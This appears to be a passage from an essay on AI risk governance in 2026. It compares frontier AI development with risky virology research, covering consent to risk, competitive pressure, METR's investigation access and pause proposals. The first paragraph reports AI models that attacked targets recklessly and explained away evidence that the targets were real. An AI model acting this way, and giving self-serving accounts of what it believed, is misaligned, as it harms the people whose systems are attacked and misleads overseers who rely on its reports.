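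Events in 2026 support the part of the reply about self-assessment. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, and thought its models had believed they were attacking simulated targets. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. It also admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but its first judgment of its models was too favorable.

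Amodei concedes that in Anthropic's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic has since given METR wide access to its records and employees for an independent investigation. In this, it has been more open than HHS, which kept the names of its P3CO reviewers secret. But the agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic would have to consent to an extension.

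Hugging Face never consented to OpenAI's test, just as the neighbors of a flu laboratory never consented to its experiments. People outside the United States also had no say in an accord between an American president and six American companies. Hansson's standard is that everyone exposed to a risk should benefit. AI may do better on this standard than pathogen research, since a family in a poor country may already use a chatbot. That benefit makes the arrangement somewhat fairer, but the family still has no choice about being exposed to the risk.

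Competition is much stronger in AI than it was in virology. OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

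Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down instead, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

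If rivals really would carry on, continued AI development is even weaker evidence of how much risk anyone finds acceptable than continued virus research was. A laboratory that stops its flu experiments removes nearly all the risk it was creating, unless someone else takes them up. An AI company may expect stopping to change very little. Suppose it believes that the whole industry has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that shutting down would reduce the chance only to 9.9%. By continuing, it accepts an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk, and may sincerely consider the other 9.9 points intolerable. But every company can reason this way, and each has an incentive to believe that its rivals would carry on regardless.
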